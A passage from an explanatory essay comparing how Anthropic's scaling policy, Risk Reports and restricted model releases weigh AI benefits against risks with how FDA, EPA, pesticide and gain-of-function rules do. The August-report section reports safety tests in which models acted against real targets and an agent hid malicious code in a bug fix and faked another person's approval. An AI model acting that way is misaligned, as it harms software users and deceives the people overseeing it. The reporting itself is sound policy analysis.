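Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on all the leading developers, so no company can get the result it wants by acting alone. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards while its rivals carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. That could leave the world less safe than if Anthropic had carried on too. The company therefore now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

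Anthropic still makes stricter promises for two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions or wait until it can. In these situations Anthropic again considers risk alone, because a pause would not let a less careful developer take the lead.

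The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. His objection is stronger because a footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer endangered the world because it had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The old policy could therefore have dealt with reckless rivals. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. This likelihood is a good reason to have an exception, though it does less to justify dropping the rule.

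In a later article, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when a particular case seems not to count, because they will be tempted to rationalise as a release approaches. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, developers will rewrite or ignore the threshold, and that they will be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses none. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about what to release and when.

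### Marginal risk

Anthropic's reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with the help of a model already on the market, and no chance without AI. A second, equally helpful model barely changes the risk, because the group needs only one. The second developer can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, but once both models are on the market, the first developer can say the same. The 1% risk would remain unless both developers withdrew their models.

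Marginal comparisons can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model raises the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points and its developer compares it only with the best existing model, ten releases will add a full percentage point, though each increase looks small. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's, makes the total increase visible. Anthropic has used 2023 as its baseline for biological weapons. But a fixed baseline does not show how much safer the world would be if one company held back, so decision-makers need both comparisons. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess both the risk its own models add and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

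Version 3 lets Anthropic rely on marginal risk but demands more of it when it does. If the company judges that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and defends going ahead partly because its own models add little, it must publish four further things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how much this comparison influenced its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or building more capable ones
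- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve the report by themselves, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy.

These are sensible checks on an argument that any company could abuse. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high, and therefore whether the checks apply. It rated no risk above "low" in its first two Risk Reports, so the extra benefits analysis and the board vote are still untested.

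### The February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophe. The company rated the risk as "very low" for sabotage by AI models, automated research, and known types of chemical or biological weapons, adding "but not negligible" in two of these cases. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in two sentences, concluding that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

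Some of these benefits come from the use of Claude. Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75% and has built tools for biologists, and more than 10,000 scientists used Claude's connections to scientific literature and similar sources in a 28-day period. The company also argues that it makes safety methods cheap and practical enough for competitors to copy, and that it could not do this as well if it were not at the frontier. It also informs the public and governments about AI. For example, it publishes research on its own models' dangerous behaviour, and it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53.

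Anthropic deliberately counted only benefits beyond those the industry as a whole provides. It therefore left out most of what its customers get from Claude, such as help with programming, because another company's model could presumably provide much of it. This approach is stricter than counting all benefits, and it resembles the FDA's comparison of a new drug with existing treatments.

The evidence for the benefits Anthropic did count is thin. The discount for nonprofits and the number of scientists who tried a tool don't show that anyone's research improved. Peltzman's use of drug sales to measure whether drugs worked had the same weakness. Anthropic also says that other developers now widely use its methods for making models behave as intended, but it doesn't estimate how much harm this has prevented or how likely others were to invent similar methods anyway.

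Anthropic admits to a larger gap, concerning what it calls "acceleration dynamics". By building powerful models, it may help others build them sooner. Competitors can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, or learn from leaks, and Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation. It might also keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, and it might bring advanced AI while computer hardware is still relatively scarce, which could make later progress less abrupt. Anthropic says it is not obvious whether the overall effect is good or bad. This effect could easily be larger than all the benefits Anthropic lists, so a favourable verdict that leaves the question open is provisional at best.

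METR, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the report's section on automated research with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low", which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's objection concerns the evidence for the rating, but if Anthropic underestimated the risk, it may also have found the risk too easy to justify.

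### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its activities up to 15 July. It raised two of its ratings.

Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that models might act against their developers' intentions where they could do great damage. The main reason was a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is describes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The institute removed the usual safeguards from several models, gave them internet access and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten runs a model took action against real targets, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for someone else's software, then used a second account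 to fake another person's approval. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

Anthropic also raised the rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types, because it had found a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors' conversations were not checked by the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, which are programs that read requests and answers and pick out dangerous ones. About 50,000 people had used the models this way. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, when it weighed benefits against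 risk in February, it underestimated the risk.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. Its list of benefits had grown to include its careful handling of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow some uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for safety laws, and its work on AI and jobs. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these claims, but says that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about the conclusion and that much depends on how the company acts in future.

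A developer can reasonably keep its verdict when risks rise if the benefits were already much larger than the risks. But Anthropic had not said how large it thought the benefits were, so nobody could tell how much more risk would reverse its verdict. In February it had written that its account of the benefits might become "more load-bearing" as risks rose. When the risks did rise, Anthropic lengthened the account but did not make it more precise.

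Anthropic is more willing to put numbers on danger. According to Mowshowitz, it estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous biological weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident. At the top of these ranges, the risk from one group is 1 in 500 per decade. Anthropic's high estimate for the total is 1 in 50, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks these figures are too low, especially for accidental release. They also cover the whole risk, not just Claude's contribution to it. Even so, critics can dispute these estimates more precisely than they could dispute a list of benefits.

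### How this compares with an FDA review

The FDA's review of lecanemab, the Alzheimer's drug, shows how far these determinations are from benefit-risk assessment as drug regulators practise it.

| | FDA review of lecanemab | Anthropic's first two Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency, after hearing outside advisers | The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
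| What they judge | One drug for one indication | All the company's models and activities together |
| Evidence of benefit | A randomised trial with 1,795 participants | Examples of the company's work, with a few usage figures |
| Size of the benefit | 0.45 points on an 18-point scale | No overall estimate |
| If the benefits fall short | The company may not sell the drug for that use | Anthropic must explain its view, but no rule stops the release |

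Judging a company as a whole can hide a bad product. Suppose a developer has two models that together do 100 units of good and 1 unit of harm, and a third that does 5 units of good and 20 of harm. The company passes a cost-benefit test, with 105 units of good against 21 of harm, yet the public would be better off without the third model. The FDA avoids this mistake by judging each drug, and each use of it, separately. Anthropic has a reason to judge the company as a whole, since its safety research and its effect on the speed of AI progress don't belong to any single model, but this only justifies assessing the company in addition to each model.

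Outside review could make up for some of the company's bias. Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, must see almost everything it leaves out of the public report, and publish their comments. The rules require a review only if a model can automate AI research to the degree set by the policy's threshold and the public report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR's public, specific criticism of the February report was valuable, but outside reviewers cannot block a release, whereas the FDA's reviewers work for an agency that can refuse to approve a drug.

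### Restricted access: one model, two sets of users

Anthropic weighed benefits against risks more directly in a decision that its written policy did not require. In April 2026 it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at cyberattacks and showed what Anthropic called a "striking leap" in test scores over its predecessor. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April the company published a 244-page system card but did not release the model to the public. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers' models reached the same level.

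A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, it would have helped both groups. Withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place until somebody else built a similar model. Giving it to defenders first offered much of the benefit with a small part of the risk, but only as long as attackers had nothing comparable. It also meant Anthropic chose which defenders got help.

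No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this decision. ai.rud.is points out that cyberattacks have no chapter, threshold or formal rating in the August Risk Report, although they influenced much of the report. This fits Mowshowitz's view that developers respond to obvious danger whether or not their rules require it. But without a rule, outsiders had no published standard for when the restriction should end.

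It ended for most purposes nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class. Dianne Na Penn, a senior product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was due to greater confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic thus seems to have treated the benefits of a wide release as obvious and waited until it considered the risk low enough.

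Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block certain work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer blocks and is available only to approved users.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, life scientists can apply for looser biological safeguards through a verification programme, and a similar programme for cybersecurity was due soon. Anthropic also offers some of the defensive benefit of Mythos 5.1 without direct access to the model, so customers cannot ask it for an attack. Its product Claude Security, available to every business on its Enterprise plan, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan customers' code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews.

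Anthropic (2026) said in an October 2024 plan, still on its policy page, that it would judge applicants for looser safeguards on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. Of these practices, this is the closest to a drug's indication, because it ties the benefit to a particular use by particular people. However, applicants do not have to prove the benefit in anything like a trial. Like natalizumab's REMS, restricted access to an AI model needs continued monitoring, in this case to catch users who lied during vetting or whose accounts were stolen.

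Limiting a release to partners also depends on keeping outsiders from using the model. In April 2026, ai.rud.is reports, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic fixed the flaw on the day it learned of it and found that nobody had taken the model's weights. But for those two weeks, one of the main safeguards of the partner release had failed, because some outsiders could use the model.

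Restricted access can also mean keeping a model inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialised for the public, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors catch up. Outsiders can benefit from such a model only through Anthropic's own research, but they still bear some of its risk, for instance if somebody steals it. The company-wide determination therefore matters more here than for a product on sale.

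### What the blocks cost legitimate users

When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

Most of the affected sessions were probably legitimate. Even if only 1% of sessions were affected, malicious users would have to account for more than one in every 200 sessions overall to be the majority of those affected. The blocks also fall most heavily on people whose work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity could do the most good. If one session in ten concerned those fields, a rate of 5% would mean that half of those sessions lost access to the stronger model at some point, while novelists and accountants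 would hardly notice the blocks.

A user who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a newer model loses only the newer model's advantage. This may be small for a student's question and large for a researcher with a problem that only the newest model can solve. A user who is refused outright loses more. The standard safeguards on OpenAI's Astra remove some of its benefit for security work. Vetted defenders keep nearly all of that benefit, but defenders who do not qualify for trusted access, or have not heard of it, get almost none of it.

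Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, and anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code. But its classifiers still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than Opus 5, and accepts that this will block some harmless work. Anthropic describes this trade-off between benefit and risk openly, but gives no figure for how much misuse the extra margin prevents or how much harmless work it blocks.

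Safeguards can have drawbacks other than blocked requests. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many innocent-looking requests. It says it has caught several attacks on its own customers this way. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data would lose that privacy, and ai.rud.is predicts that some in heavily regulated industries will leave.

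### Removing the ability itself

Blocks and vetting work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot see who uses them, and users can remove the safeguards. The company can instead try to make the model itself less dangerous before release, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data.

Suppose a developer does this, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If the previous model scored 30%, the removal has reduced the gain from 60 points to 50. The remaining five-sixths of the gain becomes available to everyone when the developer publishes the weights. A remainder this large is plausible, since writing and repairing complex software already requires a good deal of knowledge about how it breaks.

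The method also takes the ability away from both defenders and attackers. Anthropic can give a hospital's security team Mythos and everyone else Fable, but everyone who downloads an open model gets the same weights. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the missing knowledge back in, and a determined attacker may have more reason to do so than a busy defender. The developer of an open model therefore has to weigh benefits against risks for all users before release, and it cannot take the model back if it misjudges them.

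## Which laws count benefits and which forbid it?

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but the law forbids it to consider the benefits of a food additive that causes cancer. Other US laws fall in between. Under some, regulators ignore benefits when deciding whether a product is too dangerous, then consider them when deciding what to do about it. Several of these laws are decades old, so we can see how each approach has worked. The rules for AI are much newer, and most leave it unclear whether benefits count.

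### Food additives: no weighing allowed

To get the FDA's permission to use a new additive in food, a company must show with reasonable certainty that the additive is safe. The legal scholar Merrill explains that the FDA is not allowed to give any weight to the economic benefits of using it.

Congress went further for cancer with the Delaney Clause, which it passed for food additives in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960. Under the clause, no additive is safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals (US Code, 2013). The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, notes that a federal appeals court called for an "extraordinarily rigid" reading in 1987. The FDA still follows that reading, so an additive fails if it causes cancer at any dose, even one that nobody would ever eat. The clause uses the hazard test from the tablet example to decide what companies may sell.

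The clause was easier to defend when Congress wrote it. Even in the late 1970s, animal tests could show that a chemical was likely to cause cancer in people, but not how many people would get it. Regulators can't properly weigh a risk they can't measure, but they can easily apply a ban based on the hazard. AI developers rely on capability thresholds partly for the same reason.

The hardest case under the clause came in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after three experiments had found more bladder cancer in rats that ate large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and many people with diabetes used it. Nobody had reliably estimated the risk to humans or tested whether such sweeteners improved health.

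In November 1977, US Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) barred the FDA for 18 months from banning saccharin on the existing evidence and required a cancer warning on the label. It also ordered a study of whether the law should let regulators weigh such risks against health benefits. US Congress' *An Act to amend the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1980) extended the moratorium to June 1981. The FDA dropped its proposed ban in 1991 after new studies, and the warning label lasted until December 2000, according to Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin*.

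Congress turned out to be right about saccharin, but it acted because millions of people wanted the product. It could hardly have weighed the benefits, since nobody had measured them. Nobody protests to keep an obscure flavouring on the market. In 2018 the FDA barred several synthetic ones even though it was reasonably certain that they did no harm, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform*.

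In January 2025 the FDA also revoked its permission for Red No. 3, a dye that makes sweets and icing cherry red, "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). The dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that humans don't have, and the FDA said the evidence does not support claims that it endangers people. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes.

The public loses very little without Red No. 3, since sweets can be another shade of red. A strict hazard test does little damage when the product is trivial or has good substitutes. When people value the product, as they did saccharin, political pressure is likely to defeat the test, and the legislature may improvise a replacement. An AI model with hundreds of millions of users would be much more like saccharin than like Red No. 3.

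### Air and chemicals: benefits come in later

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for air pollutants such as ozone. Under the Clean Air Act, the limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". After the EPA tightened its limits for ozone and particles in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued, arguing that the agency should consider what the limits would cost.

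Their best argument was that a very strict limit could close whole industries, and the resulting poverty might harm people's health more than cleaner air would improve it. In the US Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that this could happen but still ruled against them. He wrote that Congress had known about the problem and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act. States can consider cost when they decide which factories and power plants must cut their emissions. The 1970 law also let the EPA waive a deadline for a plant whose operation was essential to public health. But section 109, which governs the limits themselves, "unambiguously bars cost considerations", according to the ruling, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act*.

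Critiques such as Resources' *Clean Air* question how large a burden society should bear for this principle. The objection is strongest for a pollutant that does some harm at any level. If every cut in ozone spares somebody an asthma attack, a limit based on health alone would be close to zero, and most traffic would have to stop. The EPA sets its limit well above zero, so it must be tolerating some harm, yet it can't cite the cost of a stricter limit as a reason. A promise to keep an AI model's risk "acceptable" has the same weakness if the developer never explains why that level is acceptable.

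The Toxic Substances Control Act governs industrial chemicals. The original 1976 law let the EPA act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the least burdensome restrictions that would give adequate protection. In 1989 the agency tried to ban nearly all asbestos products. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later because the EPA had not properly considered milder measures. Asbestos was one of the best-documented causes of death in industry, so the ruling made it doubtful that the agency could ban anything under this law.

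Congress rewrote the test in 2016. The new version, in the US Code's *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures* (2019), splits the decision in two. The EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. When choosing restrictions, it must consider the chemical's benefits, the rule's economic effects and, before banning a use, whether substitutes will be available. Under the US Code, the EPA applies the same risk test, again without considering costs, to new chemicals before they go on sale.

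The EPA can also exempt a particular use for a limited time. It may do so on any of these grounds:

- The use is critical or essential, and no feasible safer alternative exists.
- Compliance would significantly disrupt the national economy, national security or critical infrastructure.
- The chemical provides a substantial benefit to health, the environment or public safety compared with the alternatives.

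Suppose a solvent damages the nerves of people who breathe it. Households use it to strip paint, factories use it to clean metal, and aircraft mechanics use it to clean oxygen equipment, for which nothing else works. The EPA finds an unreasonable risk in all three uses. The solvent's benefits do not change that finding, but they largely determine who may keep using it. The EPA might ban the paint stripper because safer ones exist, require ventilation in the factories, and give the mechanics a ten-year exemption with conditions such as monitoring the air.

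This order has an advantage over a single overall verdict, because a manufacturer can't make a chemical look safer by pointing out how useful it is. When the EPA grants an exemption, it has to publish its reasons, so the public can see that a dangerous use is continuing because the agency judged it worthwhile. Capability thresholds resemble the first step, since a model's usefulness doesn't affect whether it crosses one. Few AI developers have anything like the second step, in which they would publish a time-limited decision that a particular use is valuable enough to continue despite the danger.

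The first step still needs some standard for how much risk is unreasonable. The EPA relies on benchmarks, such as a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. This range is easier to apply than to justify without considering what people get in return for the risk.

Some lawmakers want to weaken the 2016 test. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), the EPA would have to minimise an unreasonable risk "to the extent reasonably feasible", by cost-effective means, instead of removing it completely. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* that by the middle of the year nobody had introduced this draft or a similar one in the Senate.

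### Pesticides: the same words with the opposite meaning

The EPA must also prevent "unreasonable risk" from pesticides, but under US Congress' *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (2008), it judges what is unreasonable by "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of their use. When a pesticide protects public health, the EPA must weigh its risks against the diseases that the pests would spread. It might therefore accept an insecticide that poisons a few people a year if it kills mosquitoes that carry a deadly virus, but not if it only protects roses.

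The exception is the risk from residues in food, which has to meet a separate safety standard in food law. A risk that fails that standard counts as unreasonable under the pesticide law. Farmers choose to use the pesticide and profit from it, while the people who eat the residues usually don't know they are there.

In practice, the EPA does less weighing of benefits against risks than the law suggests. Lester, writing in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, reports that the agency mostly bases its first decision about a pesticide on numerical risk criteria. If the pesticide meets them, the EPA treats its harms as reasonable, without looking closely at whether farmers have safer alternatives. A law that requires weighing can thus become a risk threshold. One likely reason is that risk data are easier to get. Analyses of pesticides lack good data on benefits, according to *Inadequacy of Scientific and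 Economic Data in Pesticide Benefits Analyses*, an older article from Resources.

A pesticide's benefits are fairly concrete, such as tonnes of wheat saved or cases of malaria prevented. If the EPA struggles to measure those, a regulator would find it much harder to measure the benefits of a general-purpose AI model.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The worst harm a food dye or a pesticide could cause is far smaller than the catastrophes AI developers worry about. A closer precedent is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities. They might alter a flu virus to find out which mutations would help it spread between people. This could help them recognise a dangerous strain in nature or prepare a vaccine. But the altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or somebody could steal it or follow the published method, and a resulting pandemic would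 mostly kill people who had never heard of the experiment.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while it considered the risks and benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was responsible for recommending what to do next, according to the minutes of its January meeting (NSABB, 2016). To inform the board, the National Institutes of Health commissioned a risk and benefit analysis from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific and a separate ethical analysis, according to a draft NSABB report.

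Gryphon's eight-month study, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015), assessed the risk of accidents quantitatively, the risk of theft and deliberate misuse semi-quantitatively, and the benefits separately. Using different methods makes sense because researchers can model how an infected laboratory worker might start an outbreak, but they have few past attacks from which to estimate the risk of another. It is harder still to estimate how many lives a paper about mutations will save. The results had no common unit, so nobody could simply subtract the risks from the benefits.

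Gryphon's study reported even accident risk in relative terms, measuring how much the risk changes when scientists work with modified viruses instead of natural ones (Casagrande, 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). Its final report concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect anyone.

You can't tell from a ratio alone whether a risk is worth taking. A modification that makes an accidental pandemic ten times as likely matters far more if the original chance was one in a thousand a year than if it was one in a billion. The choice of comparison also affects the result. At a meeting in February 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic flu strain as the comparator. A modified virus might look alarming compared with seasonal flu but unremarkable compared with the 1918 strain. AI developers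 face the same choice when they decide whether to compare a new model with the tools of 2021 or with a rival's latest release.

The board's discussion questions, in NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016), included whether Gryphon's study had overstated or understated any risks or benefits, and which experiments were of greatest concern.

The policy that followed relied on qualitative judgment, much as the FDA does. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing proposals for research likely to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. A project qualified for funding only if its potential benefits to society justified its risks and the scientists showed that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. A similar rule could require an AI developer to show that a weaker model, or one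 with restricted access, would not provide the same benefits.

A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to replace this arrangement on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the policy. The order defines this research by its possible effects on a pathogen and on society, but leaves room for exceptions. In less than 11 years, US policy had gone from a pause to case-by-case weighing and back to a pause. The analysis gave officials better information about which experiments were riskier, but did not produce lasting agreement on how much risk the research was worth.

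### Where AI rules stand

Only one of the main AI rules below requires the people who apply it to compare benefits with risks.

| Rule | Operative test | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter (2025) | The developer proceeds only if it determines that systemic risks are "acceptable" | Not in the test itself, though they could influence what the developer accepts |
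| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain disasters | The law neither requires nor forbids it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Unclear |
| White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI (2024) | An agency should not use the AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh" its risks | Yes |

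The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must hold back a model if they find its risks unacceptable. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. A company that expected great benefits from its model could therefore choose a looser limit, much as regulators in other industries have done.

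SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass before release. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people could easily find without AI, so it accounts for marginal risk to a limited extent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. One aim is to gather evidence for later laws. A company can include a benefit test in its framework, as Anthropic has done, or judge risk alone.

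The original RAISE Act would have gone further by banning releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Whether benefits counted would have depended on how that word was interpreted. Congress included benefits in the pesticide law's definition of unreasonable risk, but told the EPA to ignore them in the chemicals law. The RAISE Act did neither, so the courts would have had to decide.

A court would probably have considered benefits when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. In everyday negligence law, that decision often depends on how useful the activity is and how much it would cost to make it safer. Before 2016, the chemicals law used the phrase "unreasonable risk" without qualification, and the judges in the asbestos case read it as requiring a comparison of costs and benefits. Congress had to add explicit words to exclude costs. A developer could therefore have argued that a model's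 medical discoveries made its risk reasonable, even though New York's lawmakers may not have intended to write a benefit test.

The question did not reach a court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended version follows California's approach and drops the ban. Ziosi reports that Illinois has a similar framework.

The White House guidance instead concerned whether an agency should use an AI system for a task that could affect people's rights or safety. The memo that replaced it in April 2025 still requires agencies to document the expected benefit of high-impact uses. Weighing benefits against risks is easier here than for a frontier model because the agency knows the task, much as a drug regulator knows the indication it is approving a drug for. A veterans' hospital that wants software to read X-rays, for example, can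 compare the software's mistakes with those of its radiologists.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None has become law. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for certain harms their models do to third parties.

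Liability would account for benefits indirectly, through the developer's decision whether to release a model. A developer would release a model if it expected to earn $500 million from it and pay $200 million in damages, but not if it expected the reverse. But the developer's earnings may differ greatly from the benefit to the public. The developer also could not pay in full for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

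A law can let a regulator block AI models, or require developers to seek approval, without saying whether the regulator should weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Drugs and food additives both need FDA approval, but the FDA can approve a drug that kills some patients, while it must ban a dye that harms only rats. A bill that creates an AI regulator would need to specify whether benefits count, or the regulator and the courts will decide.

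### Hinton's call for FDA-style approval

In October 2026 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI companies should have to prove to a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. He compared this with drug approval on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton said a company can't invent a drug and just start selling it. It has to convince the FDA, which takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars, and he wanted at least as much required of AI companies. OpenAI had just held back its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether the model would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions.

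Hinton's comparison covers one half of drug approval, the burden of proof. Putting that burden on AI developers would be a large change even if the regulator ignored benefits, because under SB 53 a developer can release a model without having to prove anything to an official.

Laws also differ in what the company has to prove. An AI regulator that copied the FDA's standard for drugs would need proof of a model's benefits, and could then approve a model that it expected to do some serious harm. If "safe" instead meant free of serious danger, as the word suggests in ordinary speech, the test would be closer to the one for food additives. The drugs clozapine and natalizumab would fail that test, and so might every frontier model that is good at finding software flaws.

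Hinton's reason for urgency favours the stricter reading. He pointed out that people are already using AI to improve AI, and guessed that things could get much worse within a year or two. If he is right, a regulator may have little time to gather evidence of benefits, and a wrong approval could be impossible to reverse. The stricter reading would also make the billion-dollar comparison misleading, because drug companies spend much of their money on trials that show whether a drug works.

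## Do the conditions that make weighing work for drugs hold for AI models?

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested drug-style approval for AI before Hinton did. In May 2026 he said the administration might require AI models that could create security weaknesses to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before public release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

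The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because several conditions usually hold. The drug has a stated use, and its maker tests it before selling it. Most of the risk falls on patients who accept it, and doctors can count the harm. The FDA can take the drug off the market, and it doesn't sell the drug itself. Some drugs fail to meet one or more of these conditions, and a general-purpose AI model fits none of them well.

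### What the proposals borrow from the FDA

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the core of the FDA's system: the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies follow the testing rules because they need the approval, and a company with other drugs in development has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. This works only if the regulator can identify the product and its maker, measure the risk, confirm that the tests took place and stop unapproved sales. Carpenter and Ezell think these conditions may not yet exist for frontier AI, though they could develop.

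The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, was more confident in *Safe before sale* (2023). It compared foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and judged the models at least as complex and potentially as dangerous. It recommended requiring regulatory approval for each foundation model before sale and a further approval for high-risk applications, with the burden of proof on developers.

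Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, sets out a more detailed procedure, based mainly on how the US certifies aircraft:

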